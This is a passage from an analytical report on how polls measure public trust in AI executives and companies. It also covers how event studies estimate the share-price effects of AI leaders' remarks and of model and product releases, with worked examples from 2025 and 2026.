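| Huang | between 26% and 29% | 45% | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| Amodei | 24% | 50% | 12% | 13% | 48% |

Huang and Amodei rank below Altman and Musk in the CNBC poll, but above them among Verasight respondents who had an opinion. Name recognition probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Verasight surveyed adults of all ages four months before CNBC's poll, and asked whether they liked these men, not whether they would trust them with AI. People who have an opinion about the head of Nvidia are also unusual, and many may own its shares. Still, Huang and Amodei, the two least familiar names, fell the most in relative standing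 when respondents had to choose between trust and distrust.

### How obscurity distorts a score

A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Let *k* be the share of respondents who know a leader, *t* the share of those people who trust him, and *g* the share of everyone else who would choose "trust" anyway. If the only answers are "trust" and "don't trust", the leader's score is:

trust score = *k* × *t* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

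Suppose two leaders are each trusted by 40% of the people who know them. Everyone knows the first, so he scores 40%. Only half of respondents know the second. If 10% of the rest also choose "trust", he scores 25% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%), even though both leaders are equally trusted by the people who know them. These numbers are invented, but the 15-point gap is about twice the real one between Altman and Amodei.

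Adding a "don't know" option changes the result in the other direction. The famous leader now has 40% trust and 60% distrust, a net score of −20. The obscure one has 20% trust, 30% distrust and 50% "don't know", a net score of −10, compared with −50 without the option. A pollster could therefore make the obscure leader look much worse or somewhat better than the famous one by changing only the list of answers.

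Morning Consult polled 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 for Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2025), about 26% viewed Altman favourably and 30% unfavourably, while 44% did not know or had no opinion. Only 18% lacked an opinion of Zuckerberg, whom 33% viewed favourably and 49% unfavourably. Altman's net score of −4 was closer to neutral than Zuckerberg's −16, helped by the larger share of voters who had no opinion of him.

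Six months earlier, Tech Oversight (2025) had published far worse ratings, with Altman at −36 and Zuckerberg at −59. The December figures were 32 points higher for Altman and 43 points higher for Zuckerberg, but differences in wording or sampling are a more likely explanation than a real change in opinion. The June results describe how many people "disapprove" of each executive, whereas the December question asked for an "overall opinion", and it is hard to think of anything in those months that would have made both men so much more popular. Polls on leaders can be safely compared over time only when the pollster has kept the question the same.

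Even a perfect count of the people who distrust a leader would combine two different attitudes. Some people may think that Altman, for example, is dishonest, while others may simply have no grounds for relying on him. A leader who wants to win over the first group has to change their opinion, whereas the second group hasn't formed one yet.

### Trust in the companies and the partisan gap

Asking about AI developers as a group avoids the problem of unfamiliar names. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. One question was about developers' benevolence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, 33% thought they did, and a quarter gave neither answer.

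British opinion was harsher in 2026. Three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

The most detailed comparison of individual companies is the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies in the United States each year. In May 2026 Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's high rank is hard to reconcile with the CNBC poll, in which three-quarters of young adults said they did not trust Anthropic's chief executive.

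Much of the difference may come from who answered. In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 Americans to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, and listed the 100 mentioned most. It then surveyed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March 2026. Each person rated two companies on six aspects of reputation, and could rate only companies they had said they were familiar with (The Harris Poll, 2026). About 325 people rated each company.

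This method leaves out everyone who had never heard of Anthropic, whereas CNBC's method probably counted most of them as distrustful. The people who knew the company well enough to rate it in February presumably included many who used Claude at work and liked it. Anthropic can therefore have an excellent reputation among people who know it even if most of the country would not yet rely on it. OpenAI's product is much more famous, so a broader group of people likely rated the company, which may have lowered its ranking.

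The publicity that followed Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon can probably explain only a small part of its rank. The talks with the department collapsed on 27 February, with only five days of the survey left, and Harris had presumably collected most of its ratings by then.

OpenAI's reputation has also become partisan. In 2024 its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok widened in the same direction. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, said that the AI firms had all shifted to the right "with the exception of Anthropic". However, The Washington Times (2026) noted that this was Anthropic's first year in the poll, so there is no earlier gap to compare. Each party may account for little more than 100 of the 325 raters, so Anthropic's true gap could be several points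 in either direction. A gap as large as OpenAI's is much less likely to be due to chance.

Harris suggests that Democrats have become more worried about jobs and about a few companies holding too much power, while the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI has reassured Republicans. It also compares AI with corporate diversity programmes, which became so political that companies could not stay neutral. The comparison is plausible, though Harris sells advice to companies facing this sort of problem.

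Companies have a practical reason to care about public trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used 2023 survey data and found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing or banning advanced AI. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation. Trust in the companies may weaken support for rules, but people who already dislike regulation may also find companies easier to trust.

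### Attitudes to AI itself

People can answer survey questions about AI without recognizing any company leader, and several pollsters have repeated such questions from year to year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It had been 40% in 2023, so opinion improved before it worsened. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still a little above its level in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%.

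Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% of 1,397 adults polled in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Yet the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time barely changed, at 21%, and more people were using it for research. Americans' growing pessimism must therefore have come mainly from something other than doubts about AI's ability to answer questions.

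The size of the negative majority depends on which answers a survey offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle option when one is offered. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found 26% positive and 46% negative, according to Fortune (2026). The interviews ran from 27 February to 3 March, during the worst days of the Pentagon dispute.

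Public opinion of AI can also improve. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, shows that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The October result is an exception to Roser's pattern, though a swing this fast is partly noise.

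### Did the leaders' warnings reduce trust?

AI leaders often warned the public about AI in 2026, and by several measures the public became more negative about it. The warnings could well have caused this, since a person who hears the head of a company call its own technology a threat to humanity has a reason to think less of the technology, and perhaps of the company. But the polls have no comparison group of Americans who heard no warnings, so they can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of everything else that happened that year. Timing alone can mislead. In Navigator's surveys, AI became more popular between September and October, around the time of Altman's and Amodei's gravest warnings in years, but few people would conclude that the warnings caused the increase.

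Leaders may also warn more often because they see that the public is frightened and want to sound responsible. Several experts suspected roughly this in the dispute over whether the warnings are marketing. Polls would then show trust falling as warnings became more frequent, even if the warnings had no effect on trust.

Young people in CNBC's survey trusted leaders who warn about AI about as little as leaders who reassure. Altman and Amodei have both said that AI could be catastrophic, and 69% and 75% of respondents did not trust them. The figures were 71% for Zuckerberg, about 70% for Huang and 65% for Nadella, who have all played such fears down. If warning badly damaged trust in the speaker, the gap between the two groups should be wider, especially since Amodei's figure is probably high partly because he is little known. The comparison is crude, because two decades of arguments about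 Facebook may also affect trust in Zuckerberg, but it offers little support for the idea that reassurance increases trust.

Fear for jobs, which grew quickly over the same period, is another good explanation for the decline. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Among adults under 30, 73% expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, compared with 61% in 2024, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). In another poll, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. The real share is probably smaller, according to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), but a mistaken belief can still reduce trust.

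The jobs explanation overlaps with the one based on executives' statements, since Axios also blamed executives' predictions of job losses for some of the public's apprehension. Amodei and others may therefore have damaged trust by talking about unemployment, even if few people took in what they said about extinction. The polls described here cannot show how much of the fear came from executives and how much from layoffs, hiring freezes or friends' stories. TechRadar thought the reasons for young people's distrust "fairly clear", because 45% of them also expected AI to harm their careers. That may be right, but the published totals do not show whether the people who expressed distrust were the same ones who expected harm to their careers.

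Data centres have also made AI companies unpopular, for more local reasons. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community and 24% supported it. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. These complaints don't depend on what chief executives have said about extinction.

Concern about AI also differs by party, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. The companies' closeness to the president is a simpler explanation for this gap than warnings that everyone heard, although Democrats and Republicans might react differently to the same warning. In the December 2025 poll for Tech Oversight, 54% of voters thought the Trump administration was too close to the largest technology companies, and 26% disagreed. But partisanship doesn't explain everything, since Gallup recorded the largest fall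 in trust in businesses' use of AI among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group.

Distrust of technology companies is also older than the current warnings. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the causes of the public's distrust "go back decades" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). This explanation is convenient for him because he has issued many of the warnings, but it is consistent with the low scores of executives who never issued any.

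### What experiments can establish

An experimenter can supply the missing comparison group by randomly assigning what each person reads. If the groups are large enough, they will be very similar beforehand, so any clear difference afterwards must come from the text.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, as Dylan Baker, Sarah Shoker and others have complained. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2025. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

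The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but, at least in the short term, no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people were much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity.

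This is strong evidence against the claim that warnings distract ordinary readers, but weaker evidence against the claim that they distract legislators and journalists. A Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so one on extinction takes the place of one on something else, even if every senator remains worried about both. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from hearing Altman repeat the same warning for three years.

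Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The average participant saw each message about three times, in varying sets of four.

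Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which performed more consistently. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can imagine happening to them. They did not examine these explanations in the test.

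The method forces people to rank messages, so it can show which message is stronger but not whether any of them works. Almost nobody might sign a petition after reading the winning message, and even the losing message might frighten people. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can lower the theme's average. That happened to mental health, where the message about AI as a good therapist did poorly. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding the best message, but no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to lose. They did not measure trust in AI companies or their leaders.

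These results fit well with the Zurich experiments. People can become more worried about extinction when they read about it and still care more about their jobs. An AI leader's prediction about unemployment is therefore likely to make a deeper impression than one about extinction.

Critics also object when AI leaders talk about their products as if they were people who think, understand and decide. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes what readers believe. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of news articles and other explanatory texts about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. They wrote two versions for each technology, with the same content but different wording. For example, one version told readers that nobody understands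 how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers discarded answers from people who failed a reading test, which left 718 participants in the main comparison.

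Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between human-like and plain language on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how AI compares with human teachers. A small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading.

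A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including one comparing AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). A Bayes factor this large is very strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). Their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed, and the evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

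The catastrophe group was small, and the researchers only compared its answers before and after reading, without a similar group that read something neutral. Some participants may have guessed what the study was about and answered accordingly. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so some of the change in those answers may have come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

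The result on testing, if it holds up, matters to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which tell the public both that AI could be catastrophic and that they test their models carefully. People who believe the warnings may become less willing to believe that the testing is careful.

None of these three experiments varied the speaker. They can show that a warning changes what people think of AI, but not whether it matters that the warning comes from Altman, who profits from AI, or from a scientist who does not. A researcher could test this by giving the same warning to three groups, attributing it to Amodei for one, to an independent scientist for another and to nobody for the third, while a fourth group read something unrelated. Participants would then rate the danger and their trust in Amodei and Anthropic. If people discount warnings from interested parties, the scientist's version should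 worry them more. If they think that an executive who warns about his own product must be honest, Amodei's version might worry them at least as much, and they might even trust him more.

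## How statements and announcements move share prices

Share prices respond to news much faster than polls do, but nobody can observe how a price would have moved if the chief executive had said nothing. Financial economists therefore estimate how the price would probably have moved that day without the news, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the possible effect of the news.

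### The event study

Economists call this method an event study. It compares a share's return (its percentage change in value) around an event with the return expected had the event not happened. The researcher first takes an ordinary period before the event, often about 100 trading days, and measures how the share usually moves with the market. Beta is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Then:

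expected return = alpha + beta × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The abnormal return is the part of a share's return that overall market movements do not explain. News sometimes leaks early or takes a few days to affect the price, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a chief executive says something alarming, and the company's shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the stock's alpha is 0 and its beta is 1.5, its expected return was −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −4.5%. A newspaper would probably attribute the whole 6% fall to the remark, including the 1.5 percentage points expected from the market's fall.

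Even the 4.5% fall may be chance, because shares also rise and fall on days without any news. If this share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5% on ordinary days, the fall is 1.8 standard deviations. Statistical significance at the usual 5% level requires 1.96 standard deviations, or a fall of 4.9%, so this fall is not significant. The remark may still have hurt the shares, but this test cannot distinguish its effect from ordinary daily variation.

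A longer window makes an effect harder to detect, because noise grows with the square root of the number of days. Over three days the standard deviation is about 4.3%, so the cumulative abnormal return would have to reach 8.5% to be statistically significant. Averaging one-day returns over 25 unrelated events reduces the standard deviation to 0.5%, so an average effect of 1% is enough. But 25 companies on the same day do not count as 25 unrelated events, because other news may have affected them all.

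The test can identify an unusual price move, but the researcher still has to find its cause. The method also needs enough price history to estimate a reliable beta. Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, which is too short a time, and SpaceX has barely enough history. Most of the evidence on AI therefore comes from the shares of other companies, such as chipmakers, software firms and the labs' partners.

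### What executives' posts do to their own companies' shares

*Executive Tweets*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, applies the method to posts on Twitter, now X. It covers posts from 2011 to 2018 by chief executives and finance chiefs of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares. The main sample has 142,560 posts by 433 executives. Musk is not included because Tesla did not join the index until 2020.

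The researchers used software to sort the posts by topic. More than half had nothing to do with business, and most of the rest were about topics such as products, customers and conferences. Only 1,139 posts, or 0.8%, were about the company's finances. The researchers then calculated each company's abnormal return on the day of a post, allowing for the company's own posts and for whether it had published results or other filings.

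Only the financial posts came with a noticeable price movement. On average, each came with an extra 0.4% of movement in either direction and a 0.2% rise. The extra movement is statistically significant, but the rise is significant only at the looser 10% level. Both are small compared with ordinary noise. Abnormal returns in the sample had a standard deviation of 2.2% a day, so a 0.2% effect from a single post would be too small to detect.

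An executive might also post because the shares are already rising, but positive returns still followed when the researchers looked separately at posts made before the market opened. The effect of earnings results is harder to rule out. Executives posted more about finances around earnings announcements, and controlling for whether results came out that day does not account for whether they were good, so some of the rise may be due to the results.

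Executives seem to influence share prices by speaking personally, even when they repeat what the company has said. Their financial posts moved prices more when they closely resembled something the company had posted in the previous two days. Companies that repeated their own earlier posts got no such response. The researchers think investors find a named person more credible than a corporate account. Executives' financial posts also moved prices when the company had posted nothing similar, presumably because they contained new information.

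If these results carry over to AI, an essay by Amodei on extinction or a post by Musk on the future of humanity should usually not move their own companies' shares, while a comment on revenue or computing costs might. But the results may well not carry over. The sample ended four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the study did not examine how an executive's posts affect other companies' shares, where AI leaders appear to have had their most dramatic effects.

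### Releases of new models

Outsiders can try a newly released model, so a release announcement is much easier to check than a prediction. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 from other developers. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They measured weekly growth in AI use and how strongly each listed company's shares tended to move with it.

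They ranked companies by this sensitivity. On average, shares in the top fifth outperformed those in the bottom fifth by 1.7% from the day of a frontier lab's release to the fifth trading day after it. Adjusting for several well-known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, cut the gap to 0.9%, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Responses to the other developers' releases were weaker.

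Some of the 1.7% would probably have appeared without any release. In weeks when no frontier lab released a model, the most sensitive companies still did better by 0.34%. The gap also began before the release date. Traders may have heard that a model was coming, or labs may prefer to launch when investors are already optimistic.

AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, was the most sensitive company in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD was among those whose shares tended to fall when AI use grew quickly. The study is therefore better evidence of which businesses investors expect to gain from AI than of how far they believe the labs.

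These results also depend on which releases a researcher includes. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading AI models. Nearly all of those models were closed, meaning only the developer can run or modify them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across 47 releases, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. With the two groups combined, there was roughly no effect. Researchers who study share prices must also choose which releases to include. Björkegren's windows covered 15 trading days on either side of each release, so a lot of other news could also have affected yields.

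Individual cases can show what investors thought they had learned from a release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market reaction to that model with the reaction to Kimi K3, which another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026. Both models were close to the best of their day, and the broad US indices fell by almost identical amounts, but the individual stocks that lost value were quite different.

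| Price change | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | not available | −17.1% |

DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for its comparable model, and reported that training the underlying base model had cost about $5.6 million. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, at around $79 million. If top models were that cheap to make, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips than investors had assumed. Moonshot did not claim that Kimi K3 was cheap to train, and its prices were close to those of the leading American labs. Taboga thinks Moonshot therefore looked like one more supplier at the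 existing price, which was worst for rival labs with little to sell besides their models.

These price changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and Taboga does not present them as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July chip shares were also falling generally while the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. Nvidia's fall in January 2025 is still too large for a weak market to explain. Even if its shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, the index's fall would account for only 6 of the 17 percentage points, and Nvidia's own fall contributed to the drop in the index.

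The timing fits the idea that people believe what they can check. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but share prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after many people had downloaded the model and analysts had examined it. Liang made no sales pitch. Others later challenged DeepSeek's own claim about training costs, but anyone could test the model and see its price.

Investors can react strongly to credible news but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, apparently because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

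### The fall in software shares in February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, handle tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell software and information to professionals fell sharply. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that its parent company, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was down nearly 18%. LegalZoom fell 19.7%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer about 13% and the financial data company FactSet 10.5%.

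The S&P 500 fell 0.84% that day. Assuming a beta of 1, Thomson Reuters had an abnormal return of about −17%, nearly seven times the 2.5% noise in the earlier example. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, but it is hard to identify what caused it.

Anthropic's launch is a plausible cause of the share-price falls, because several of the companies hit hardest sell legal information and services. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments, blamed the legal plug-in for Thomson Reuters' fall, though he added that "sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later".

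But software shares were already falling before the plug-ins came out. A large fund that tracks them fell 4.6% on the Tuesday, its sixth losing day in a row, after losing 15% in January, according to The Edge Singapore. Earlier that week, a broker had also cut its target price for Thomson Reuters shares from C$300 to C$190, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. The advertising group Publicis, which dropped more than 9%, had published results the same day.

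The software industry also had older problems. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, pointed out that software companies' growth had never recovered from its slump after the pandemic boom, that layoffs hurt firms that charge per user, and that investors disliked how much of their staff's pay came in new shares. Paul Wick of Seligman Investments told Struta that he saw hardly any sign of large companies replacing their software suppliers with AI-written alternatives. Investors were reacting to the effect they expected Claude to have on future sales. The plug-ins plausibly gave them a concrete reason to act on a fear they already had.

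During a sell-off in software shares that lasted for days, Anthropic released a version of Claude aimed at financial work on 5 February, and shares in financial services companies fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). JPMorgan analysts estimated that software companies had lost around $2 trillion in value over the previous year, and Fortune (2026) quoted them calling it the largest such fall outside a recession in over 30 years.

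A second shock came on Monday 23 February, when Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, could modernise software written in COBOL, which runs on IBM's systems. COBOL is a mid-20th-century programming language that many banks and insurers still use for their core systems. IBM's shares had their worst day in more than 25 years.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reports an event study of this episode. The study covered eight companies that earn money from maintaining or modernising old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, and sixteen banks, insurers and payments firms that use such systems. It used seven other software and infrastructure companies as the market benchmark. Over the three days centred on Tuesday 24 February, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.4% for the maintenance and modernisation companies and −2.6% for the financial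 companies.

Gong also reports a window that excludes Monday the 23rd, and there the figures shrink to −0.9% and +0.3%, so almost all of the fall came on that day. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim having caused the fall, but investors had another reason to worry that Monday. A firm called Citrini Research had published a scenario in which AI destroys so many jobs that unemployment reaches 10.2% in 2028, and an index of software shares touched a ten-month low. Gong's benchmark removes the effect of any fear that hit software companies in general, but not of a fear that hit IT services firms, which employ a lot of people, harder than the rest.

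All eight companies also reacted on the same few days, so they provide much less evidence than eight separate events would. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right.

The claim about COBOL was not entirely new. Anthropic had held a webinar on modernising old financial systems in August 2025, and another on Claude Code for IT services companies on 27 January 2026. Around the second webinar, the same eight companies had an average abnormal return of −2.2%, about a third of the later fall. By late February, when investors were nervous and the press was paying attention, the claim seems to have hurt share prices far more.

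Share prices rebounded the next day, when Anthropic announced another set of plug-ins, for investment banking, wealth management and human resources, and stressed that it was developing them with established companies. Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal (2026), in *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally*, reported gains of between 0.4% and 5.3% for partners including FactSet, DocuSign, Salesforce and the London Stock Exchange Group. Intapp, which makes software for professional firms, rose 7.1%, Intuit 2.8% and the S&P 500's software index 1.4%. IBM recovered 3.5%.

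Anthropic's plug-ins had caused alarm three weeks earlier, but shares rallied when it announced more of them. Its change of tone may not have been the only reason, because the partnerships were real agreements that gave the partners a share in the new business. Dennis Dick, a market strategist, thought software shares had fallen too far. The recovery was also small. FactSet's shares would have needed to rise nearly 12% to undo their loss of 3 February.

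### When the news is only a remark

All these announcements came with a product, a price or a contract, so the effect of the executive's words can't be separated from the effect of the news itself. The best example of words alone is a remark by Jensen Huang of Nvidia on 7 January 2025. An analyst asked him about quantum computers, experimental machines that could one day solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. Huang said that 15 years would be an early estimate for "very useful" quantum computers, 30 years would be a late one, and 20 years was one that "a whole bunch of us would believe".

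*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang just tanked quantum-computing stocks* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that on Wednesday Rigetti Computing closed down 45%, Quantum Computing Inc. 43%, IonQ 39% and D-Wave Quantum 36%. Losses exceeded $4 billion in early trading, according to *Quantum computing stock bubble pops after Nvidia CEO warning* (Axios, 2025). These shares were very volatile, but even if they had typically moved 10% a day, falls of this size would be far outside the normal range.

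The only other news that could explain the falls was Quantum Computing Inc.'s announcement that it would sell $100 million of new shares (Today in the Markets, 2025). Such a sale usually lowers the share price by spreading the company's value over more shares. But the other three companies' shares fell by similar amounts without such an announcement, so Huang's remark is by far the most likely cause of the general fall.

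Experts already thought that everyday uses of quantum computers were far off before Huang said so. His remark probably mattered so much because nearly all the value of these companies depended on profits in the distant future. If an investor expects a company to be worth a fixed sum once useful machines exist, and discounts future money at 15% a year, then extending the expected wait from 15 years to 20 halves the company's value today. The actual fall was close to that. The same delay would hardly matter to a company with large profits now.

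The shares had also risen sharply, Rigetti's by as much as 1,654% in a year, so some holders were probably looking for a reason to sell. D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, said Huang was "dead wrong" and that companies such as Mastercard were already using D-Wave's technology. Baratz knew the field well, but he had an obvious interest in disputing Huang's view. Huang appeared to have less at stake, and later said he had not known that any quantum computing companies were publicly traded.

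Huang could not easily take back his remark about quantum computing. In March 2025, Nvidia held a "Quantum Day", at which he invited people from the industry to explain why he was wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in quantum computing companies fell anyway.

Altman's comment about a bubble is a much weaker example of a statement moving share prices, though headlines treated it the same way. In mid-August 2025 he told journalists that investors had become too optimistic about AI. He said that in bubbles "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (McIntyre, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Is Dangerous Bubble*). On Tuesday 19 August the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, its biggest drop in three weeks, while Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir fell 9.4% (Fortune, 2025).

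The timing weakens the case that Altman's remark caused Tuesday's fall. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, noted that he had spoken late the previous week, and Edwards (2025), in *Sam Altman might be right*, was discussing the remark an hour before the market opened on Tuesday. Investors could have sold on Monday, but any fall that day was smaller than Tuesday's. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology report was also circulating, which claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Nolan considered that report the likelier trigger and thought Altman's remark might have deepened the fall.

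Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had expressed a similar opinion a month earlier, when he argued that the largest companies were more overvalued than in the dotcom boom of the 1990s.

Nvidia's fall wasn't very unusual either. The S&P 500 lost 0.7% that Tuesday. With the worked example's beta of 1.5 and noise of 2.5%, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.5%, or one standard deviation, well short of the usual threshold. Palantir's fall was more striking, but investors had been arguing about its high valuation for some time. Altman may have added to the nervousness, but we can't tell from the price data how much.

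Nvidia's Jensen Huang tried to reassure investors after software shares collapsed on 3 February 2026, telling a conference in San Francisco that the idea of AI replacing software tools was "illogical". The selling spread to India, Japan and China on 4 February, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools* (2026). His remarks did not stop the selling, though it might have been worse without them.

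Several differences may explain the contrast with January 2025. Quantum computing investors relied mostly on expert opinion, and Huang was an expert with no evident motive to talk the shares down. He had a commercial reason to reassure software investors, who could watch Claude do legal work for themselves. Software is also a far larger industry, with many analysts and real profits to study. Two remarks are too few to show which difference mattered most.

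### Confidence in private companies

OpenAI and DeepSeek have no public share price, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. The most visible sign of confidence in a private company is the price at which investors put money in. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collected the recent rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Announcement | New money | Valuation | Reported sales |
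| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | not given |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion a year |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion a year |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | about $2 billion a month |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion a year |

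Confidence in both companies clearly grew, but a funding round is very weak evidence of the effect of any particular statement. Months pass between rounds, and sales grew so quickly in the meantime that they would hide the effect of almost anything a chief executive said.

The announcement date can also mislead, because investors may have agreed to the price earlier. OpenAI announced its $852 billion valuation in March 2026, after the public backlash over its Pentagon deal. But the Japanese investor SoftBank had signed its part of the investment on 27 February, the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. It did so at a valuation of $730 billion, which the $122 billion of new money raised to $852 billion. The price was therefore set before the backlash, and the March figure cannot show that investors were unconcerned by it.

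Peterson describes other faults in headline valuations. The company multiplies the price of its newest shares by its total number of shares, although the newest ones often carry protections that the others lack. Some investors also sell computing services to the lab, so they can profit from the deal even if the shares do poorly. The announced sum may also include promised money. OpenAI's $122 billion was what investors had committed, and Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier.

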